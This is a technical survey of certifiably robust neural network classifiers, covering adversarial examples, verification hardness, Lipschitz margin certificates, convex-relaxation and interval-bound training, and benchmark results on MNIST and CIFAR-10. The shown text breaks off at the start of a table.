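# Neural networks built to be certified: convex relaxation, randomized smoothing, Lipschitz-bounded, distance-based and monotone models

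## What it means to certify a classifier, and why ordinary networks resist it

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. For a certified classifier, a computation can prove that no change to a given input below a stated size alters the prediction. Interest in such models grew out of the discovery that ordinary networks are extremely sensitive to small, carefully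 chosen changes.

### Adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Random noise does far less damage. When the researchers added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, yet about half of the predictions were still right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

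Finding these perturbations turned out to take little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described them as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and gave a method that needs only one gradient. The method computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the best-known example, reprinted in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after imperceptible noise is added.

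A norm and a radius define which changes to an input count as small. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. In the ℓ2 norm, distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and in the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single coordinate. A classifier is robust at x if it gives every input in the ball the same label.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

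An attack searches the ball for a point that the classifier labels differently. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed search shows very little, because the ball contains infinitely many points and a better search might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that soon after a major machine-learning conference announced its accepted papers for 2018, other researchers reported that many of the defenses among them did not adequately protect their networks. Adversarial training, which feeds attacked inputs back into the training data, has the same weakness in principle. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the attack used in training only approximates the worst point in the ball, so the training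 minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

A certificate is a proof, computed on the model itself, that the prediction is constant throughout a perturbation ball around an input. The ball's radius, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool with no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

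A certificate also proves only that a prediction is stable. If the model misclassifies x, the certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction everywhere within the certified radius. A classifier that labels every input "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every input. The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. If cat is one of ten equally common classes, the classifier that always predicts "cat" has a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius.

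A certificate can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate, the stronger kind, is proved mathematically from the model's weights. A probabilistic certificate relies on random samples of the model's behavior and holds with a confidence that the user sets in advance, such as 99.9%. Higher confidence requires more samples.

### The cost of an exact answer

Given a trained network, an input and a radius, a complete verifier either proves that the prediction is constant on the ball of that radius around the input or produces a counterexample. This check is exact and needs no special network design, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the underlying problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

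Their argument turns logical formulas into networks. Take a formula made of n clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is the classic NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Now give a network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It can compute a negation as 1 − x, and a clause with entries q₁, q₂, q₃ as

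1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1 and equals 0 if none is. The sum of all the clause outputs reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Anyone who could always decide whether the network can output n could therefore solve 3-SAT.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, so a component has to force them to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that the component Katz and colleagues had built for this allowed every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the flaw in a different way. Sälzer and Lange also traced the problem's difficulty to determining which ReLUs are active and which output zero. Once that pattern is fixed, what remains is a linear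 program, which can be solved in polynomial time, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

Verification remains hard even for networks with simple shapes. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) treats robustness directly and shows that several ℓ∞ versions of the problem are co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, here an adversarial example, but a "yes" answer may not have one. Unless NP equals co-NP, which few complexity theorists expect, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness.

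These are worst-case results, and verification is often easier in practice. The verifier of Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and was about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could handle. An ImageNet classifier, however, computes millions of ReLUs for each image. The alternative is to give up exactness and look for a short proof, accepting that the search will sometimes fail.

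### The margin rule

The shortest such proof uses the Lipschitz constant of F, the function that maps an input to its vector of scores. This constant, L, is the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the scores by more than L times d. The margin at an input x is the top score minus the runner-up. If L is small and the margin is large, no small change to x can make another class score highest.

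The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and δ a perturbation. Write a for the change in the score of y when the input moves from x to x + δ, and b for the change in the score of j. The lead of y over j changes by a − b. Measure distances in ℓ2. The two changes are coordinates of the total change in the scores, so

a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

Under this constraint |a − b| is largest when a and b are equal in size and opposite in sign, which gives |a − b| ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖. The lead of y over j was at least the margin to begin with, so it stays positive as long as

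‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

Since j was arbitrary, no class can overtake y inside that radius. In ℓ∞ the Lipschitz condition bounds the change in each score separately, |a| ≤ L‖δ‖ and |b| ≤ L‖δ‖, and both changes can reach these bounds at once in opposite directions. The difference can then reach 2L‖δ‖, so the certified radius is margin / (2L). Brau and colleagues give a single formula for every ℓp norm, with the factors √2 and 2 as special cases.

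Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network (L at most 1) gives its top two classes the scores 3.1 and 1.9. The margin is 1.2, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. The input passes the usual test, which requires a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With L = 10, the same scores would certify a radius of only 0.085, and the input would fail. The margin alone doesn't determine the radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger, but L grows by the same factor, so the radius stays the same.

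### Datasets, radii and norms

Most published figures are for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small color pictures in ten classes, each made of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive each as 150,528 numbers. Smaller experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Papers give radii as fractions of 255 because image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1.

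On CIFAR-10, the usual radii are 36/255 in ℓ2, often with 72/255 and 108/255, and 8/255 in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, they are 36/255, 0.5 and 1, all in ℓ2. The choice tends to depend on the method. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) describe 36/255 as customary for Lipschitz networks and 1 for classifiers smoothed with noise, and report results for both.

Certified radii in different norms cannot be compared directly, even when the numbers look similar. On CIFAR-10, a change at the standard ℓ2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by only about 0.65 of a level. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to move by 8 levels at once, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, twelve times the standard ℓ2 radius. But a certificate for ℓ∞ 8/255 guarantees only 8/255 in ℓ2, so neither standard certificate implies the other. Tsuzuku and colleagues encountered this problem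 when they compared their method with a rival based on convex relaxation. Converting their median certified radius of 1.02 from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ reduced it to 0.036, below the rival's 0.1, although they judged their guarantee to be much larger in ℓ2.

### Why the rule fails on an ordinary network

Any standard network of matrix layers and ReLUs has a finite Lipschitz constant. (Transformers with ordinary attention layers do not.) But Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that for three layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

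An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L can be computed, and it is enough for a valid certificate. A matrix stretches ℓ2 distances by at most its spectral norm, which is its largising singular value, and ReLU never stretches them. The factors multiply across layers, so L is at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. Szegedy and colleagues already used this product bound and remarked that "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear." But the eight layer bounds they list for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, are between 2.75 and 11 and multiply to about 790,000. With that constant, a comfortable margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.000009, while changing one color value of one pixel by a single level moves the image by 0.004.

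A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see where the excess comes from. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x) and has spectral norm √2. The second adds the two entries after the ReLUs and also has spectral norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, twice the true constant. Addition stretches distances by √2 only when both entries change by the same amount, which never happens here because one ReLU is off whenever the other is on. The product bound multiplies the worst cases of the two layers even when they cannot occur together.

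*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same defect differently, noting that the bound holds for every 1-Lipschitz activation and makes no use of the fact that the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. If each ReLU in the toy network is replaced by an absolute value, which is also 1-Lipschitz, the same weights compute 2|x|, for which the bound of 2 is exact. This is one reason the choice of activation matters so much in networks designed around the product bound.

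The excess compounds with depth. Ten copies of the toy network in sequence still compute |x|, with constant 1, but the product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a true radius of 0.85 is certified as only 0.0008. The bound is similarly loose for trained networks. On a small ordinary network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, while an attack typically needed a perturbation of 0.97. They traced most of this 80-fold gap to the layer-by-layer bound, which was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. The margin rule accounted for only a factor of about two. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound for ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, with the steepest slope they could measure on 200,000 images, which is a lower bound on L. The two differed by some 40 orders of magnitude.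 The product was already about 10²⁷ before training.

Even a perfect bound would not solve the problem for these networks, because their outputs change steeply near the data. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and two models. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No method can certify that prediction at a radius of 36/255, because the prediction changes within that radius. A 1-Lipschitz model certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image. By the margin rule, its margin is only about 0.34, one thirtieth of the ResNet's.

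A useful certificate needs a network whose output changes slowly around its inputs and a bound tight enough to show it. Ordinary training provides neither, and designers can respond in three ways. They can compute a tighter bound by tracking the set of values each layer can actually produce, then train the network until that bound is small. On the toy network with x between −1 and 1, interval bounds place the output between 0 and 2, while a convex relaxation finds the exact range, 0 to 1. Designers can also leave the network as it is and average its answers over random noise, which limits how fast the averaged output can change by an amount that depends only on the noise. Or they can restrict the network from the start to orthogonal layers, distance neurons or monotone functions, so that its architecture limits how the output can respond, though this lowers clean accuracy.

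## Training against a convex relaxation: Wong and Kolter, 2018

A bound based on the values each layer can produce may take far longer to compute than a product of spectral norms. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, made such a bound fast enough to compute at every training step and trained ReLU networks to satisfy it. As far as they knew, these were by far the largest networks with proven robustness at the time.

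### The triangle and the linear program

The adversarial polytope, as Wong and Kolter call it, is the set of score vectors that the network produces for inputs in the ball of radius ε around x. If the correct class has the highest score at every point of this set, the classifier is robust at x. The set is usually not convex, and exact verifiers face the hard problem of finding its worst point. The method instead encloses the set in a larger convex one, where the worst point is easier to find. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the larger set, it also does throughout the polytope, so the classifier is robust at x. If another class scores higher somewhere in the larger set, the method gives no certificate, although that point may not correspond to any input in the ball.

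Only the ReLUs make the set non-convex. Suppose that the input t of a ReLU stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u over the whole ball. If l is at least 0, the output equals t, and if u is at most 0, the output is zero. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. When l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is undecided, because the bounds do not settle whether it is on or off. Its graph is then a bent line, flat from l to 0 and rising with slope 1 from 0 to u. The relaxation replaces this line with the triangle whose corners are the two ends and the bend. If z is the output, the sides of the triangle are

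z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

No smaller convex set contains the graph. Rüdiger Ehlers had already used this triangle in 2017, as one step inside an exact verifier.

Replacing each undecided ReLU with a triangle makes every constraint linear. A linear program can therefore find the correct class's smallest possible lead over one rival under these constraints. An MNIST image has nine rival classes, so it needs nine programs. If all nine minima are positive, the prediction is certified.

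A standard solver could handle a few images this way. But each program has a variable for every activation in the network, and training would need new programs for every image at every step.

### One backward pass instead of a solver

Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by working with the dual of the linear program. They multiply each constraint by a number, which must be nonnegative for inequalities, and add the results. The combined constraint holds for any such multipliers, and if they make all the intermediate variables cancel, it gives a bound on the objective. Multipliers that do this form a feasible dual point, and solving the dual means finding the ones that give the best bound. Every feasible point gives a valid bound, though it may be weak, so a good guess can replace the exact solution.

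The toy network that computes the absolute value of x shows how this works. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The input of each ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper sides of the two triangles are

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Multiplying both inequalities by 1 and adding them gives a + b ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. Interval bounds give 2 because they keep only the separate ranges of a and b, both 0 to 1. The relaxation gives a tighter bound because both inequalities contain x, and the x terms cancel in the sum.

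In a large network, a single modified backward pass produces suitable multipliers. Ordinary backpropagation starts with a vector at the output and multiplies it by the transposed weight matrices in reverse order. At each ReLU, it keeps the entry if the ReLU is on and sets it to zero if off. The modified pass starts with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. It treats ReLUs that are certainly on or off the same way and needs a new rule only for the undecided ones.

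Let q be the coefficient of an undecided ReLU's output z in the formula for the lead. If q is negative, a large z reduces the lead, so the pass replaces z with the upper side of the triangle, whose slope is u/(u − l). If q is positive, a small z reduces the lead, so the pass replaces z with a lower line αt. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, because z ≥ 0 and z ≥ t together imply z ≥ αt. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper side. The pass then multiplies q by the same number whether q is positive or negative, which makes the whole pass linear.

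At the input, the pass ends with a vector g. If h is the total contribution of the network's constant terms, then throughout the ball

lead ≥ g·x + h − ε‖g‖₁ − Σ s|l| max(0, −q).

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g, and ε‖g‖₁ is the most that g·x can fall when each input coordinate moves by at most ε. The final sum runs over the undecided ReLUs, each with its own l, q and slope s = u/(u − l). It accounts for the upper sides, which pass above the origin at height s|l|. If no ReLUs are undecided, the sum is zero and the bound is exact, because the network is linear on the ball. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of g replaces ‖g‖₁.

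### When the fixed slope loses

The fixed choice of α has a cost, which shows up when the toy network's output is the difference a − b instead of the sum. This difference equals x, so its maximum is 1. Intervals find that value at once, since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The full linear program also gives 1. But the one-pass method uses α = ½, which means it replaces b with the lower line −x/2, and

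a − b ≤ (1 + x)/2 + x/2 = x + ½,

which reaches 1.5 at x = 1. At that point the lower line puts b at −½, a value that no ReLU can output. With a general α the bound is 1 + α, so α = 0 would have been exact.

| Output of the toy network | True maximum | Intervals | Full linear program | One pass, fixed α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, the absolute value of x | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a − b, equal to x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

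The one-pass bound is therefore not always tighter than the interval bound, even though the relaxation behind it is always tighter. Other verifiers differ mainly in how they set the lower line. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that Fast-Lin, a 2018 verifier, uses the same slope as Wong and Kolter, while its successor CROWN sets α separately for each ReLU.

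In deeper networks, the cancellations usually matter far more than the fixed slope. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. At a radius of 0.05, its first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, and the convex bound was close to that range. A layer-by-layer interval computation gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47 for the same output.

### Bounds for every layer and the robust loss

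The triangles depend on l and u, which the method must first compute. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and constant term β, the exact range is w·x + β plus or minus ε‖w‖₁. These ranges determine the first layer's triangles. The method then treats the input of each second-layer neuron as an objective and bounds it from below and above with the same backward pass. Those bounds determine the second layer's triangles, and the process repeats layer by layer up to the scores. The bounds get looser from layer to layer, because a wider range at one layer makes its triangles larger and leaves more ReLUs undecided in later layers.

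Wong and Kolter train the network to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the ball, whereas adversarial training minimizes an underestimate of it. To compute the bound, they set the correct class's score to zero and each rival's score to minus the proven lower bound on the correct class's lead over that rival. The cross-entropy of these scores is the robust loss. No input in the ball can have a higher loss, because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores and rises whenever a rival gains on the correct class.

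For example, suppose that, of three classes, the correct one is proven to outscore the others by at least 2 and 0.5. The artificial scores are 0, −2 and −0.5, and the robust loss is ln(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁰·⁵), or about 0.555. Even if both bounds are exact, the true worst-case loss may be lower, because the two leads may be smallest at different points in the ball.

Every step is differentiable, including the computation of l and u, so ordinary gradient descent can minimize the robust loss. Some MNIST runs failed to converge when they used the full radius from the start. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 over the first half of training solved this.

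Training also changes the network in ways that tighten the bound. The term ε‖g‖₁ penalizes weights, and many of the learned filters were sparse or entirely zero. In the MNIST network, few ReLUs remained undecided in any layer, and about 90% of the third layer's ReLUs were always off.

After training, the same computation can test an input without the correct label, by checking whether the predicted class keeps its lead over every other class within the radius. The test flags the input if it cannot prove this. If an attacker alters a correctly classified image within the radius and changes the predicted class, the test always flags the altered image, but it also flags some harmless images.

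### What the first experiments found

Wong and Kolter trained a small network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a hidden layer of 100 neurons on MNIST. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps while staying inside the ball. The certified error bound in the table below is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean error | Attacked error | Certified error bound |
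|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
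| SVHN, 0.01 | robust loss | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On MNIST, training with the robust loss raised the clean error by only 0.73 points, and the method certified 94.18% of the test images at radius 0.1. The true robust error lies between 4.11%, the error under attack, and 5.82%, the certified upper bound. For the network with standard training, the method could not certify any correct predictions at this radius. The largest radius it could certify for that network was typically about 0.007, compared with 0.1 after robust training.

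The other datasets were harder. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, robust training more than doubled the clean error. The gap between the attacked error and the bound was smallest on HAR, a set of smartphone sensor readings labeled with human activities. It was less than half a percentage point, on a network with only one hidden layer. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the paper's table lists a certified error bound of 40.67% and an attacked error of 33.74%, but its text gives 42.09% and 34.52%.

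A classifier can have a tight error bound and still be too inaccurate to be useful. In another experiment on HAR, the bound stayed within about half a percentage point of the attacked error as the radius grew, but the clean error rose from 9.20% at a radius of 0.05 to 47.66% at 0.25. At a radius of 1, the bound, the attacked error and the clean error were all 81.80%, as would happen if the network gave every input the same label.

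### How much the bound misses

Salman and colleagues measured how much of the looseness comes from the triangles and how much from the fixed choice of α. They solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the ranges of the hidden neurons, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. They also ran an exact verifier with a one-hour time limit.

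For a small MNIST network trained with the robust loss at a radius of 0.1, the exact verifier found a true robust error of 14.45%. The full linear program gave an upper bound of 17.24%, and the single backward pass gave 18.32%, so the relaxation added about three points to the true error and the single pass added about one more. For the same architecture after adversarial training, the exact verifier could only place the error between 16.25% and 34.37%, while the upper bounds were 61.59% from the linear program and 71.34% from the single pass. Solving the program in full still left a large gap, and Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each layer separately can do better, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier. This limit matters much less when the network has been trained to suit the relaxation.

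Newer verifiers haven't removed the need for such training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a modern branch-and-bound verifier on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Branch-and-bound splits undecided ReLUs into their "on" and "off" cases and computes a bound for each, so with enough time it can get past the barrier. The network's accuracy was 88.23% on clean images and 73.26% under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. With up to ten minutes per image, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

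### A semidefinite bound from the same months

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed another trainable certificate at the same time. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* describes their method for networks with one hidden layer, which bounds the gradient instead of the activations. Let f be a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. Inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, f can rise by at most ε times the largest ‖∇f‖₁ in the ball. The gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden activations, which for ReLUs lie between 0 and 1. The method allows each slope to take any value in that range, independently of the others.

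Maximizing ‖∇f‖₁ over all these slopes is still hard. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The objective to maximize has the form yᵀMy, where M comes from the network's weights and each entry of y lies between −1 and 1. A well-known relaxation of MAXCUT replaces yyᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which is convex. Here too, every feasible dual point gives a valid bound, and computing that bound requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Training updates the dual variables along with the weights, so a certificate is available at every step.

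M doesn't depend on the input, so one solution for each pair of classes works for the whole test set. But the bound ignores which ReLUs are certainly on or off near a given image. In the toy network with output a − b, the relaxation allows both ReLUs to have slope 1 at once, which never happens, so the bound is 2 instead of 1.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues reached a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error bound of 35%. Wong and Kolter's 5.82% certified error is far lower, but it comes from a deeper convolutional network, which the semidefinite method could not handle. To compare the methods directly, Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a network with the same architecture as theirs that Wong and Kolter had trained on the linear-programming bound. That network had a lower certified error, 26%, but its error under attack was 22%, compared with 15% for Raghunathan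 and colleagues' network.

They then evaluated each network with the bound used to train the other. The linear-programming bound for the semidefinite network was 99%, and the semidefinite bound for the linear-programming network was 93%. Both networks withstood most attacks, so fragility does not explain these figures. Training had made each network easy to certify only with the bound used in that training.

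### Random projections and CIFAR-10

Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took about five hours to train on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Most of the computation comes from the terms that contain absolute values. To find ‖g‖₁ for every neuron in a layer, the method needs every entry of each g, which takes one pass through the network per input coordinate. That means 784 passes for an MNIST image and would mean 150,528 for an ImageNet image. The sum over undecided ReLUs requires another pass for each of them. In the worst case, the total computation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

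Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced this to linear growth by using random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If r is a vector of independent standard Cauchy numbers, then g·r has the same distribution as ‖g‖₁ times a single standard Cauchy number. The median absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is 1, so the median of |g·r| over many random vectors is close to ‖g‖₁. Because the fixed α makes the backward pass linear, sending r through the network gives g·r with no need to compute g. A similar estimate covers the undecided ReLUs.

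On MNIST, ten random vectors trained a network about as well as the exact bound, and an epoch took less than a minute. Most of the other experiments used 50 vectors. Because an estimate can fall below the true value, a certificate requires either the exact bound or a more cautious estimate that holds with a chosen probability. Computing the exact bound takes less memory after training than during it, because there are no gradients to store.

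The paper also gives rules for computing the dual one layer at a time. These rules extend the method to residual networks (ResNets), whose skip connections carry activations past some of the layers. This made the method feasible on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet reached 53.89% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, up from the previous best of 20%. Training it for 60 epochs took about 28 hours. The table below shows accuracies, with De Palma's 2026 results for comparison.

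| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.2 million weights | 2/255 | 61.09% | 47.25% |
| Large, 2.5 million weights | 2/255 | 68.72% | 53.41% |
| ResNet, 4.2 million weights | 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% |
| De Palma | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| Small | 8/255 | 27.76% | 20.75% |
| Large | 8/255 | 19.44% | 16.57% |
| ResNet | 8/255 | 28.67% | 21.78% |
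| De Palma | 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% |

Making the network larger helped little. At 8/255, the large network did worse than the small one, although it had about eleven times as many weights. Wong and colleagues attributed this kind of inefficiency to the robust loss, whose penalty on the weights drives many filters to zero and leaves much of the network unused.

Their remedy was a cascade, a sequence of networks each trained on the examples its predecessors could not certify. At test time, the first network that can certify its own prediction gives the answer. The ResNet cascade appeared to raise certified accuracy at 2/255 from 53.89% to 63.59%, but Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificates are invalid. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image, and the second certifies it as a cat. If the image is altered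 slightly, the first network may certify it as a dog, and that becomes the cascade's answer. Both networks' certificates are correct, but the small change has switched which network answers. On one MNIST cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%, an attack exploiting this flaw reduced the accuracy to 11.17%. The flaw does not affect the single-network results. When Mangal and colleagues retested the small and large CIFAR-10 networks, the certified accuracies were within one point of the published ones.

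The usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255 also comes from this work. Wong and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, so they multiplied the ℓ∞ radius by √(d/π), where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 when d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Counting all 3,072 color values would have given about 63/255. At 36/255, their ResNet had a clean accuracy of 61.20% and a certified accuracy of 51.96%.

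Much of the later progress on ℓ∞ certificates for ReLU networks came from separating training from verification. De Palma trains on a blend of scores on adversarial inputs and interval bounds, pushes the network's internal features toward those of an adversarially trained teacher, and then certifies the network with branch-and-bound. Interval bounds are looser than the triangle relaxation but have proved easier to train against.

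## Interval bounds and the paradox of certified training

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each activation and ignores relations between neurons. Matthew Mirman and colleagues trained networks on such bounds in 2018. Later that year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that this crude method, with a careful schedule, produced networks with higher certified accuracy than much more complex relaxations had.

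### A box at every layer

An ℓ∞ ball is a box, and IBP encloses the activations of each layer in another box. A vector μ gives the center of the box and a vector r its radius in each coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and constants β turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + β and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The signs disappear from the radius because, in the worst case, every incoming activation moves in whichever direction pushes the neuron the same way. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval.

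For example, if a neuron has weights 1 and −2 and its inputs have centers 3 and 1, each with radius 0.5, then its center is 1 and its radius is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. It therefore ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 before the ReLU and from 0 to 2.5 after it. The whole computation takes about as much work as two ordinary forward passes, whereas the exact dual bound of Wong and Kolter needs a pass for every input coordinate.

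Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of looseness by merging the last linear layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose the correct class scores 2h and a rival scores h, where the hidden activation h lies between 1 and 3. If the scores are bounded separately, they range from 2 to 6 and from 1 to 3, so the rival could lead by as much as 1. But the difference between the scores is h, so the correct class always leads by at least 1.

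### Making the training work

The interval loss is the cross-entropy of the worst scores that the boxes allow. Minimizing it from the start gave unstable training. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimized

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss),

starting with κ = 1 and lowering it slowly, usually to ½. They also raised ε gradually from zero, which mattered more. A final training radius somewhat larger than the test radius often helped too. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the long schedule by rescaling the initial weights so that the intervals grow steadily, adding a regularizer and placing batch normalization before each ReLU.

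The method raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both new figures come from an exact mixed-integer solver limited to ten minutes per image, with a linear program as the fallback when time ran out. Gowal and colleagues also certified 6.13% of ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at a radius of 1/255, compared with the 0.1% accuracy of always guessing one class.

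The CIFAR-10 result may be partly due to adversarial training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports, from correspondence with Gowal's team, that the team needed an extra loss on attacked images to reach the 68.44% certified error in its paper, which was computed with intervals alone. Without that loss, the certified error was 73.52%.

The same 2019 paper introduced CROWN-IBP, which bounds all the hidden layers with intervals and then bounds the output with a single backward pass using CROWN's linear bounds. This takes much less computation than CROWN alone, which needs a backward pass to bound every hidden neuron. A weight β mixes the resulting linear bound with the plain interval bound, and training usually moves from the linear bound toward intervals as ε grows. The linear bound stabilizes early training, when interval bounds are loosest.

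### Tighter bounds, worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested the natural expectation that training against a tighter bound gives a better network. They trained the same small convolutional networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they used it to certify one ordinarily trained MNIST network and computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

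| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
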